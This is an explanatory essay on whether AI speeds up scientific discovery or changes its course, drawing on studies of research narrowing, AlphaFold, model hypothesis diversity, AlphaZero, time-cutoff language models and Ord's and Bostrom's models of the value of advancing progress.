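The size of the retreat matters more than where it begins. In the baseline equations, the distance is about 0.10 with almost no automation, rises to about 0.19 at its peak, and stays there with nearly full automation, so firms end up far more adventurous than they were without AI. With the other values, the distance starts at about 0.10, peaks at about 0.15, and ends at about 0.04, well below where it started. Bazzichi and colleagues chose these values for illustration and didn't estimate them from data, so we can't use the model to predict which outcome to expect. They also show that if distant combinations didn't create extra opportunities for rivals, more automation would never make firms less adventurous.

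The two models differ on timing. In Gans's model, better AI can end the narrowing, while in Bazzichi and colleagues' model, narrowing may begin only after AI does much of the research. Gans's model more easily explains the narrowing that Hao and colleagues report, since people still did nearly all the research they examined. But the available data could have influenced which topics were studied, which would explain the narrowing without either model.

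### Earlier tools

Long before AI, scientists chose problems that suited their tools. X-ray crystallography requires proteins to form crystals, so structural biologists favoured compact, soluble proteins over those in cell membranes. Cryo-electron microscopy images frozen proteins without needing crystals, and has since become the preferred method for membrane proteins and large complexes.

In the 2000s, a program called Phaser made it easier to solve a protein's structure by using the known structure of a similar protein as a template. This favoured proteins with relatives that biologists had already solved. AlphaFold has weakened that advantage, because its predictions can also serve as templates. Hill and Stein found that by early 2024, AlphaFold predictions made up more than half of the templates that biologists reported using for proteins without a solved relative.

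Tools outside structural biology have broadened research when they became cheaper or easier to use. Fiona Murray and colleagues (2016) studied genetically engineered mice, which became easier for American academics to use after agreements with DuPont in the late 1990s. More new researchers entered the field and explored more varied questions. Abhishek Nagaraj, Esther Shears and Mathijs de Vaan (2020) found that cheaper satellite images from the Landsat programme also made research more diverse.

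AlphaFold's effect on basic biology resembles these cases, because it gave everyone free information about proteins that few people had studied. By contrast, most of the papers that Hao and colleagues examined used AI tools that required researchers to supply the data, which draws researchers toward data-rich problems. Economists call this the streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, likewise expect the benefits of AI tools to differ between data-rich biology and physics, where there are few anomalies to learn from.

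Tools can influence what scientists study even after better tools arrive. Thomas Stoeger and colleagues (2018) found that the properties that had made some human genes easier to study decades earlier largely predicted how much attention biologists gave each gene. Many neglected genes seemed important for disease, and newer methods could have handled them. This is evidence that a narrow focus can last, but it also means that scientists already favored convenient problems without AI. Research that uses AI could therefore be narrow but no narrower than research without it.

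### Passing or lasting?

Part of the narrowing may come from old methods. The most common in the AI papers included support vector machines, which sort examples into categories, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901. Both need many measurements. A system that can reason from a few observations, or run its own experiments, might be just as useful to scientists who have little data. Hao and colleagues recommend AI that helps scientists gather new observations. However, their preliminary results for the years since 2023, when large language models came into wide use, look similar to those for earlier periods.

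Mohnen and Gans found that AlphaFold shifted research toward proteins with known structures, and that this shift grew each year through 2025. The shift could reinforce itself. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 experimental structures, and later systems will learn from the ones that biologists are solving now. If biologists solve few proteins from unfamiliar families, later systems may have less relevant data to learn from, which would make those families even less attractive to study. A laboratory that solved such a protein would pay for the whole experiment but get only a small part of the benefit to future AI.

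Funders can resist this. From 2000 to 2017, the US government's Protein Structure Initiative chose proteins from large families in which nobody had solved a structure. But fewer than 3 per cent of the chosen proteins led to a deposited structure, and each structure cost between $66,000 and $138,000.

We can't tell from measures of breadth alone whether a change of course has lasted. Suppose scientists write 90 papers a year on data-rich problems and 10 on data-poor ones. If AI triples the output on data-rich problems and has no other effect, the data-poor share falls from 10 per cent to less than 4 per cent, but discoveries about data-poor problems still come when they would have without AI. If half the people working on data-poor problems also switch to data-rich ones, those discoveries come later. The share falls in both cases, so we need to know whether the amount of work on data-poor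 problems has fallen too.

A field could also become as broad as it was before but cover different topics. If this change in topics were temporary, we would expect researchers to return to the neglected problems once their tools could handle them, and to catch up within some years. Otherwise, those problems would stay neglected, and later work would build on whatever researchers had studied instead.

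AlphaFold offers a possible test, because its public database originally left out viral proteins, for safety reasons, and very long proteins, because they took too much computing power. Biologists studying these proteins had less help from the database, so their choices are a rough guide to what others would have done without it. If predictions for these proteins become available, economists could see whether research on them shifts in the same way. The comparison would be imperfect, especially for viruses, since the Covid-19 pandemic changed what virologists studied at about the same time.

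## Do AI researchers find what people would have found?

The biologists who used AlphaFold chose their own questions. Other AI systems now propose hypotheses, design experiments and prove theorems, so we can compare their ideas with people's. But most of these systems learned from what people wrote, so it is often hard to tell whether a system found a result or reproduced it from its training data.

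### Do different models have the same ideas?

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 102 papers on materials science and biology to 12 language models from four developers. In one task, which had a right answer, each model read a summary of a paper's experiments and tried to work out the hypothesis behind them. In the other, it read the whole paper and proposed new hypotheses to extend the work. Each model answered ten times. They then used an embedding model, like the one behind the map of patents, to compare the answers on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

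When models proposed new hypotheses in materials science, two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.72, and two from different developers' models averaged 0.64. In biology the figures were 0.76 and 0.69. A scientist therefore gets only slightly more variety by consulting a second company's model than by asking the first one again.

Bisht and colleagues call this the "hypothesis hivemind", after *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of everyday requests. That study gave each model 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. For 79 per cent of the requests, the average similarity among one model's answers exceeded 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared time to a river.

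But two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they can score as similar even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two or three times as often, so there is some real repetition. The river also appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers about time in Schaeffer and colleagues' study. Neither study collected answers from people, so we can't tell whether the models' answers are more alike than people's.

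This is a serious problem for the hypothesis hivemind too. A similarity of 0.64 is below the level that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas, although the requests were so different that the figures aren't strictly comparable. Bisht and colleagues also report that ten materials hypotheses from one model amount to only 2.9 distinct hypotheses, and ten from ten different models to 3.6. These numbers are Vendi scores,

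$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right),$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between the hypotheses, divided by the number of hypotheses. Ten identical hypotheses score 1, and ten with nothing in common score 10. But if every pair among the ten has a similarity of 0.71, the score is only about 3.2. So ten genuinely different ideas on one subject could count as three. The experiment is good evidence that models from different companies differ little more from each other than one model does from itself. It is poor evidence that they have few ideas. Giving the same papers to human researchers would help to settle that.

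Models could agree perfectly with each other and still differ from people. Twelve models could all propose something that no person would have considered. Even if they all proposed the most obvious next step, they might depart from the human course, because people spread out across many questions. In Price's lottery, people who reached at random picked hundreds of different apples. If they had all reached for the best apple, they would have picked only that one. Clancy's estimates suggest that ordinary researchers seldom duplicate each other. If AI researchers agreed much more often, they would work through the available questions in a different order, even if each question was one a person might have chosen. Their course would also depend less on luck, since a second run with the same models would go much the same way.

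How varied the models' answers are may depend on what people ask for. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, and any laboratory can easily change a prompt.

### Results that people already had

In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave it one of its first tests. His group had spent years studying how certain mobile pieces of bacterial DNA get into many species when the viruses they depend on usually infect only one. The pieces make their own protein shells but need a virus's tail to get into a bacterium. The group had found that the pieces can use tails from many viruses, and so reach many species, but it hadn't yet published this. Two days after Penadés put the question to the co-scientist, it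 gave the same explanation as its top-ranked hypothesis.

New Scientist reported that the system was given material including a 2023 paper by Penadés's own group, whose title already says that these pieces of DNA steal tails from viruses. The system still had to work out that the tails could come from viruses that infect other species. Penadés told the magazine that all the parts of the answer had been published in different places, and that the system had put them together.

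This gives the date-shift view limited support. An AI system that started from the same question and papers reached the same answer much faster. But people had chosen the question and had already done the experiments that made it answerable. The co-scientist also proposed four other leading hypotheses, some of which led the group to start new work. If the group hadn't already known which hypothesis was right, it would have had to test them and might have started with a different one.

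The enzyme case of September 2026 is less clear. Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that its model Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If those findings reached the model that Anthropic used, through training or in some other way, the match is evidence of copying. If they didn't, this is a multiple discovery involving an AI system, which would be very good evidence that AI and people make the same discoveries. Historians have the same trouble telling whether the discoveries of anaesthesia were independent. For an AI system, a complete record of its inputs could in principle settle the question.

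A similar confusion arose in mathematics in October 2025, when OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. That is useful, but it doesn't show what an AI mathematician would discover.

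### The same openings in a different order

One way to rule out copying is to use a system that has never seen human work. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and still arrived at the twelve most popular human openings. So far, this is what someone who thinks discoveries are inevitable would expect.

The order was different, though. Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022) compared AlphaZero's training with centuries of recorded human games. In the early human games, White nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and players took up other first moves over time. AlphaZero began by trying all the first moves about equally often and gradually settled on a few. People and AlphaZero ended up with many of the same openings. Chess therefore supports the first of the three claims but not the second.

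Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) asked whether AlphaZero had also learned concepts that people hadn't. They compared the activity inside its network for lines of play that it preferred with the activity for lines that it rejected, and treated any consistent difference as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples and it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games. Then they showed four leading grandmasters positions that depended on these concepts, let them study AlphaZero's moves, and tested them on new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

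Only four players took part, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. But if grandmasters can learn such concepts from a few examples, people are capable of understanding them, and yet centuries of play had not made them part of ordinary chess knowledge. People might have found them eventually, but by then they would have known many other things that AlphaZero never needed.

Chess makes comparison easy because the board is fixed and everyone agrees on who has won. Experimental physics is closer to ordinary research. In 2016 Mario Krenn and colleagues in Vienna described Melvin, a program that combines simulated lasers, mirrors and other optical parts and checks whether they produce a desired quantum state. It found arrangements that the physicists had failed to find, and some were hard to understand. Krenn later realised that one used a principle from a 1991 experiment, which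 physicists had largely neglected.

Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari (2025) used an algorithm to design gravitational-wave detectors, and many of its designs outperform the best human plans in simulation. According to Quanta Magazine, one design looked like a mess until the physicists worked out the purpose of an extra three-kilometre ring of light. It reduced quantum noise using a method that Russian theorists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried to put into practice.

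Each program had only a simulator and a score to improve, with no access to the earlier work, and each produced an idea that people had already had and then dropped. The designs look strange, but these two cases are better evidence for convergence than most results from language models, because the programs had nothing to copy. The ideas also came at a different point in the sequence from the one people seemed to be heading for.

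An AI system can also make the right predictions without the explanation people found. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* discusses research by Keyon Vafa and colleagues on a network that learned to predict orbits. The network predicted them well, but when the researchers tried to recover the force law behind its predictions, they didn't get Newton's law of gravity. The network would have been little help with tides or falling apples, which Newton's law also covers. As with Bohm's theory and Bell's theorem, what a researcher finds next can depend on the explanation as well as the predictions.

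### The mathematics of 2026

AI has made its fastest independent progress in mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) mention two striking results that leading models contributed to while the team was working on *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. One is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and the other is a construction in which a solution of the Navier-Stokes equations breaks down after a finite time.

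The first result shows why mathematics suits AI. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps given by polynomials. It says that if a certain determinant of a map's derivatives is a constant other than zero, the map can be undone by another polynomial map. A map with such a determinant that sends two different points to the same place refutes the conjecture. Finding one may be enormously hard, but a computer can check it almost at once. Several mathematicians had published proofs of the conjecture that turned out to be wrong. A counterexample saves others from trying to prove it, so it changes what people do next as well as what they know. The Navier-Stokes result is a long argument, which takes far more work to check.

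On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even a Lean proof establishes only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Mathematicians will still need time to judge whether the statement means what the manuscript's title suggests, whether anyone had proved it before, and whether the method is new.

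In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro proved number 281 on Bloom's list, using a method related to ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over a long time. Another contributor to the site then noticed that the result follows quickly from two older theorems, one of which Erdős had proved with Harold Davenport in 1936. So people could have proved the result decades earlier, by an easier route than the AI system took, but nobody had.

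First Proof may be the fairest comparison so far. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. They had already proved the answers but kept the proofs encrypted for about a week. AI systems solved some of the questions, and the mathematicians could then compare these solutions with human proofs that no model had read. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the eleven, told Scientific American that the correct AI solutions he had seen had the flavour of nineteenth-century mathematics, meaning that they relied on established techniques, whereas he and his colleagues hoped to build new theories. He was judging a few proofs by the models of early 2026, and newer models are much stronger. If his judgement still holds, AI would supply answers faster than it supplies the theories people would have built while looking for those answers.

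First Proof can't test which questions an AI system would ask, because people chose its questions. People also chose the question behind a physics result that Anthropic (2026) describes in a review of recent research. Physicists had found that a quantity in particle theory, generally assumed to be zero, is not always zero. They had only complicated expressions for it, and a model found a simple formula. Anthropic considers the physicists' finding the main result and says their paper would have been interesting without the formula. However, the formula made further work possible, and the physicists report using the same approach for gravity. So a model that only answers people's questions can still affect which questions they take up next.

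### Training a model on the past

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more direct test. He would train an AI system only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (The Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*). Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, also propose testing whether AI can independently rediscover known breakthroughs. They and Hassabis want to measure how capable AI is, but the same experiment could also test the date-shift view, because we know what people discovered after 1911 and the model wouldn't.

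The cutoff year for the training text affects what success would mean. In 1907 Einstein had the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and in 1911 he published a paper on how gravity bends light. A model trained on that work would be completing a programme that Einstein had begun. A test of whether a model would have begun such a programme itself should use only text from before 1907, or even from before his 1905 papers.

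The prompt matters in the same way. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models are good at generalising from data and deriving consequences, but can't invent a kind of explanation that language has no template for. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he accepts that a model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. A test that put those assumptions in the prompt would only confirm that the theory follows from them, which we already knew.

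In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model they trained on 260 billion tokens (words and parts of words) of English text from before 1931. It was the largest model of this kind they knew of. They suggest testing whether it can arrive at the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935, the ideas in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, or the photocopying process that Chester Carlson patented in 1942. They haven't reported results from such a test, but they did measure how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

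A related model could also write a few very short computer programs after seeing examples, although digital computers didn't exist when its texts were written. This is far short of inventing the computer. Its best result was to reverse a simple cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

Michael Hla trained a small model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 to test whether it could reach later discoveries in physics. When he described the results of landmark experiments to it, it sometimes answered that light comes in definite quantities of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. He says the model is too small to reason much. Its answers also depended partly on his choice of experiments, since he picked ones that we now know to be important and nobody could have made that selection in 1900.

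Leakage of modern text into the training data is a constant problem, because old books have modern introductions and footnotes, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Levine and colleagues filtered their texts, but the model still contained information about the division of Germany after the Second World War, and an earlier version could name laws that President Roosevelt signed. They also used present-day versions of Claude to train the model to hold a conversation, which may pass on modern habits. A few leaked facts are harmless for most purposes, but a single modern footnote about relativity could invalidate this test.

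Researchers can at least check whether later text has leaked into a model's training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a model whose training text stops in that year and tests it on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. If the model can recall events from after 1913, later text has leaked in. But the test only detects leaks about the events on its list. A model could fail to recall the moon landing even if its training text included a later paragraph about curved space.

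The other problem is that the models with the least risk of leakage have the least text to learn from, and much of that text is badly scanned. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional scans learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. *Chronologic (2026)* compares how well models represent the past. When models had to write their own answers, the conversational version of Levine and colleagues' model scored 22.6 on knowledge, against 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was trained on modern writing about the past.

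We would learn very little if a model this small failed, because a model that can write only one-line programs won't discover general relativity, whether or not physics could have taken another course. Levine and colleagues estimate that there is enough old text to train a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT, released in 2022. Such a model might still be too weak for the test.

A later cut-off would allow a more capable model but leave fewer subsequent discoveries to compare with its output. *SciTBERT* (2026) offers a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025, trained only on scientific papers, patents and web pages that existed by then. These models turn text into numbers and don't write hypotheses, but researchers could use the same dated collections to train models that do.

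If a capable model trained only on text from before a certain date made one later discovery, that would be weak evidence for the date-shift view, which is about the order of discoveries. A better test would be to choose, say, 20 later discoveries, let the model work with simulated experiments, and record when it found each one. Twenty discoveries make 190 pairs, and the experimenter could count how many pairs came in the human order. Several runs would show how much the order varies by chance, which we can't learn from human history. The experimenter would also need to keep any findings that weren't on the list, because they could show that the model had taken a different course.

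### Testing models on what people found next

In the meantime, researchers can test ordinary models on results that came out after their training ended. Uzunoglu and colleagues asked models for chemical formulas of materials with given properties, and for changes to DNA sequences that would produce a desired pattern of activity. A model succeeded only if it produced the exact formula or sequence that researchers had reported.

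They wanted to know which training data leads to discoveries, and they built on a theory of why language models state falsehoods. The key quantity, $\hat\mu$, is the share of training documents whose fact appears only once in the whole collection. If many facts appear only once, the collection probably missed many others, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to see new ones. A model whose probabilities reflect this will often state things it has never read, some true and some false.

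Uzunoglu and colleagues suppose that some unseen statements form a frontier, where each has a probability of between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true, and that almost everything beyond it is false. If the model's probabilities are accurate and the collection is large, the share of its statements that are discoveries lies roughly between

$$\alpha(1-\rho)\hat\mu \quad \text{and} \quad \beta\hat\mu,$$

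where $\rho$ is the fraction of its new statements that fall beyond the frontier. With $\hat\mu = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.3$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.5$, between 3 and 10 per cent of what it states would be new and true. Discoveries also come with errors. If a quarter of its frontier statements are true, it makes three false ones for every discovery.

In the experiments, models trained on data with more one-off facts recovered more of the later results, in both fields and with two families of models. The same model architecture, applied to the same chemistry, makes more or fewer discoveries depending on how often facts are repeated in its training data. Training an AI system on a different selection from the same literature could therefore change the course of its discoveries.

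This is good evidence that models can reach some human results before reading them. But the scoring can't detect whether models would change the course of discovery, because it would count an excellent material that no laboratory had reported as a failure.

Other studies found the models weaker on new science. In *InquiTree* (2026), AI agents did worse on research questions from papers published after the models' training ended. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found a similar weakness in predictions, judging by its title. Both studies are from the first half of 2026, so they don't cover the latest models.

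These studies also have leakage problems. The forecasting study counts an answer as leaked only if it contains the exact name of something that appeared after the cut-off and that nobody could have invented independently. A model that remembered a later method but not its name would be credited with discovering it. *IdeaScientist* (2026) acknowledges that blocking searches for later papers doesn't erase what a model remembers. It tested for such memories by asking five models about ten later papers each, giving only the titles, which can detect a clear memory but can't rule out a vague one.

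*Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from the British government research agency ARIA, describes testing AI systems in imaginary worlds with different rules, so that they can't find the answers in their training text. This is a better test of whether AI can discover anything new than one based on human results. But people have never done research in those worlds, so there is no human course of discovery to compare with the AI's.

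### What keeps AI near the human course, and what draws it away

A model trained on human writing starts with human concepts and human opinions about what is interesting. Developers then usually adjust it toward answers that people rate highly, and Bisht and colleagues argue that this pushes its hypotheses further toward the consensus. Their example is battery materials, where models may favour the families that are already common in the literature.

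They also think such a model would probably have dismissed the crystal pattern that Dan Shechtman saw in 1982, which was impossible under the accepted theory. That may be true, but many crystallographers also dismissed it for years. An AI that copies the consensus will reach much the same conclusions as most researchers, but the course of human discovery also depends on the few who ignore the consensus. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, worries that AI models resemble excellent students who can answer any question but don't ask unexpected ones.

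Some of those few had convictions that the evidence didn't require. The Ruffian, Ian Leslie's newsletter, mentions Michael Faraday, whose religion led him to expect the separate forces of nature to be related. A model trained on Faraday's writing and on that of people who disagreed with him has no obvious reason to pursue one such belief for decades. Nor does it have an obvious reason to pursue the philosophy that helped some of Kuhn's scientists toward energy conservation. If AI researchers don't share these commitments, they may be slower to make the discoveries that the commitments led people to, but they may also sooner notice things that the commitments kept people from seeing.

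The published record also leaves out much of what scientists know, including most failures and most of the practical skill that a chemist picks up in a laboratory. In 2016 Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained a program partly on failed attempts from old laboratory notebooks, and it predicted the conditions for making new crystals better than experienced chemists did. Without such records, an AI system may repeat experiments that several laboratories have given up without publishing, though it might occasionally succeed with one that they gave up too soon.

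Faster testing should lead AI to try ideas that people would not. Suppose each of many ideas has a one in 200 chance of working and would take a doctoral student four years to test. Hardly any student should try one, so people would leave them all alone. If an AI system can test each in an hour, it can get through 200 in less than nine days, with about a 63 per cent chance that at least one works. This applies to searching for mathematical counterexamples, but much less to crystals that somebody has to grow.

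Memory can have a similar effect. A model that has read about many fields may combine ideas from distant ones early, while a person would start with the methods of their own field.

Training on checkable results may eventually matter most. AlphaZero had no human games to imitate, so it made its discoveries in a different order from people. Developers increasingly reward language models for proofs that a computer accepts or programs that pass tests, and that reward doesn't favour a human style of solution. Bisht and colleagues want to extend this to the natural sciences by using simulators to check a model's ideas. That could free AI from the consensus in the literature, but the simulators contain the physics that people have already worked out. A program that learns from a simulated gravitational-wave detector can find a better design, but somebody would have to build that detector before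 the program could discover any error in our theory of gravity.

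## What is it worth if only the dates move?

Suppose the date-shift view is right, and that laws, habits and wisdom keep pace with the discoveries. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord points out that the value of making discoveries sooner depends on whether humanity also ends sooner. Most people would probably welcome earlier progress because life has on the whole become longer, freer and more prosperous, but Ord notes that this argument leaves out humanity's eventual end.

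### Adding up the future

Ord draws humanity's future as a curve. Its height $v(t)$ is the value of humanity's condition at time $t$, in units of value per year, and it runs from now ($t = 0$) to the end date $\tau$. The total value of the future is the area under the curve:

$$V = \int_0^\tau v(t)\,dt.$$

A utilitarian could take $v(t)$ to be all the happiness in the world at time $t$ minus all the suffering. Others could include knowledge, art, equality or the natural world.

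The method works only if we can at least roughly measure value and add it up, and if each part of it belongs to a particular time. This rules out, for example, the view that what matters is the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, because the value of a new life would then depend on all the lives before and after it. Ord also gives a good year the same weight whenever it happens, and considers only futures of finite length. The area doesn't include parts of morality that aren't about value, such as unbreakable rules.

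Now suppose that humanity has four years left, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and that AI moves everything forward by a year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Everything a year early, same end date | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Everything a year early, including the end | 2 | 3 | 4 | none | 9 |

Either way, people skip the year worth 1. If something outside their control, such as an asteroid, fixes the end date, they get a new final year worth 5. If progress itself causes the end, for example because somebody invents a weapon that no civilisation survives, the end also comes a year earlier and nothing replaces the skipped year. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, because you reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer song.

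In general, an advancement of length $d$ removes a slice worth about $v(0)\,d$ from the start of the future. If the end date is fixed, it also adds a slice worth about $v(\tau)\,d$ at the end. The change in total value is therefore

$$\Delta V \approx \bigl(v(\tau) - v(0)\bigr)\,d \quad \text{(fixed end)}, \qquad \Delta V \approx -v(0)\,d \quad \text{(moving end)}.$$

With $v(0) = 1$, $v(\tau) = 100$ and $d = 1$ year, the results are $+99$ and $-1$. They don't depend on the shape or length of the curve in between. A civilisation with a million years left gains the same from the advancement as one with a thousand, if the final level is 100 for both.

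These numbers look like good odds. If the chance of a fixed end is $p$, the expected change is $100p - 1$, so the advancement is worth having whenever $p$ is above 1 per cent. Ord gives a similar example, in which the final years are ten times as good as the present and the chance must be above 10 per cent, and he considers this a promising way to defend progress. But it depends on the last years being very good. If humanity declines before the end and $v(\tau)$ is only 0.5, the advancement loses value even with a fixed end date. (The sign can also flip the other way. Someone who thinks the suffering of farmed animals makes the present worse than nothing should be glad to skip a year of it.)

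### Faster for good

An advancement removes time from the start of the future, while a speed-up removes some from every part. If progress becomes 1 per cent faster forever, humanity gets through 1,010 years of development in 1,000. For a speed-up by a factor $\gamma$, the time saved over the whole future is $(1 - 1/\gamma)\,\tau$. Since it comes from everywhere along the curve, each year lost has the average value $\bar v$. With a fixed end date, humanity spends the saved time at roughly its final level, and with a moving end date it doesn't get that time back:

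$$\Delta V \approx \bigl(v(\tau) - \bar v\bigr)\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\right)\tau \quad \text{(fixed end)}, \qquad \Delta V = -\bar v\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\right)\tau \quad \text{(moving end)}.$$

If value rises in a straight line from 1 to 100 over a future of 1,000 years, its average is 50.5. A 1 per cent speed-up saves about 9.9 years, and is worth about $+490$ if the end is fixed and $-500$ if the end moves. Both the possible gain and the possible loss are larger than for the one-year advancement. But the speed-up is worth having only if the chance of a fixed end is above about 50 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the advancement. The threshold is higher because the speed-up gives up good years as well as mediocre ones.

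The moving-end formula holds for speed-ups of any size, unlike the fixed-end formula, which holds only for small ones. It implies that a permanent tenfold speed-up would leave humanity with a tenth of the value it would otherwise have had. A temporary speed-up would do less damage. If everything in the next century happened in ten years and the old pace then returned, people would lose nine-tenths of the value of that one century, and the world would stay 90 years ahead of its original schedule.

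All this assumes that people still experience time at the normal rate. If AI somehow also made everyone think and feel ten times faster, each calendar year would contain ten years of experience, and a tenfold speed-up with a moving end would lose nothing.

### Hastening what would happen anyway

Someone who helps to build AI sooner may not be causing a speed-up, even if AI makes progress permanently faster. Suppose that AI will eventually make all progress ten times faster whatever anyone does, and that a company makes this happen a year early. The progress that would have taken that year then takes about five weeks, and everything afterwards comes about eleven months sooner. The later pace is the same as it would have been, so the company has caused only an advancement.

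Ord thinks the same is probably true of farming, which people began independently in at least five parts of the world. Historians disagree more about whether the Industrial Revolution would have happened if it had not begun as it did, and the phonetic alphabet arose only once. So the evidence on multiple discovery affects how much credit a pioneer deserves. Barnett and his co-authors regard the full automation of work as inevitable and desirable, but if it is inevitable, hastening it has only the value of an advancement.

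Single discoveries raise the same problem. If somebody else would have found a cure for a disease twenty years later, the first discoverer has given the world twenty extra years of the cure rather than a permanent improvement.

Because the value of an advancement doesn't grow with the length of the future, other changes can easily outweigh it. Suppose humanity has a million years left, with an average value of 100 units per year. Making each year 1 per cent better would be worth a million units, while the one-year advancement would be worth at most 99. Ord estimates that in such a future, arriving a year early is worth about as much as raising our chance of surviving the near future by one in a million. He thinks the increase in our chance of survival is much easier to achieve.

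Ord concludes that advocates of progress should either learn more about how progress affects extinction or try to change where humanity is going instead of how soon it gets there. That could mean hastening protective technology, better institutions or moral progress relative to everything else. He notes the uncomfortable consequence that if advancing everything at once is bad and advancing some parts of it is good, then advancing the remaining parts must be even worse than advancing everything. On the date-shift view, people can still attempt such a change of direction, but AI won't bring one about by itself.

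### Delay against extinction

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, made speed look overwhelmingly important by estimating how many people could live around the stars of our local supercluster of galaxies. Even if they were all biological humans, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling those stars. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about $10^{29}$ lives per second.

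Bostrom nevertheless concluded that people who want to maximise total wellbeing should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of the time available, while extinction wastes all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so by this reasoning, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

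That figure depends on humanity being fairly safe afterwards. If we escaped one danger but then faced a 1 per cent chance of extinction in every later century, we could expect to last about 10,000 years, and cutting the risk now by one percentage point would be worth about a hundred years of delay. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, describes a challenge of this kind in the philosopher David Thorstad's paper "High risk, low reward". A hundred years is still longer than most proposed delays.

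### People alive now

These totals don't show who gains and who loses. In the four-year example with a moving end, people are better off in each of the first three years, and the whole loss falls on the fourth. If the end is centuries away, nobody alive today bears any of the loss. Ord finds it troubling to justify progress this way, since it takes from people at the end of history to benefit people now. But someone who thinks our main duties are to people who already exist, not to bring more people into existence, could accept this justification.

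On that view, the dates can matter enormously. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligent AI led to cures for ageing and disease, having them a year sooner could save around 60 million people. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, which is how long they would live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If superintelligence would kill everyone with probability $x$, building it raises their life expectancy when

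$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

that is, when the risk is below about 97 per cent. If the new medicine extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Life expectancy is a poor guide at the extremes. With a 96 per cent risk, people could expect 56 years instead of 40, but they would almost certainly die at once, and few would choose that gamble. Some of Bostrom's later models therefore give less weight to extra years for people who already have many. In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he says he doesn't endorse considering only existing people as the correct view overall, but thinks it may be part of a better one.

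Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research makes AI less dangerous in the meantime. Under most of his assumptions, the answer is a few years at most. Roughly, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than the chance of missing out on AI's benefits by dying that year. A person with 40 years left has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. Humanity as a whole would miss out only through some other catastrophe, which might have a 0.1 per cent chance each year. So people who care about all future generations should be willing to wait much longer than people who care only about those now alive.

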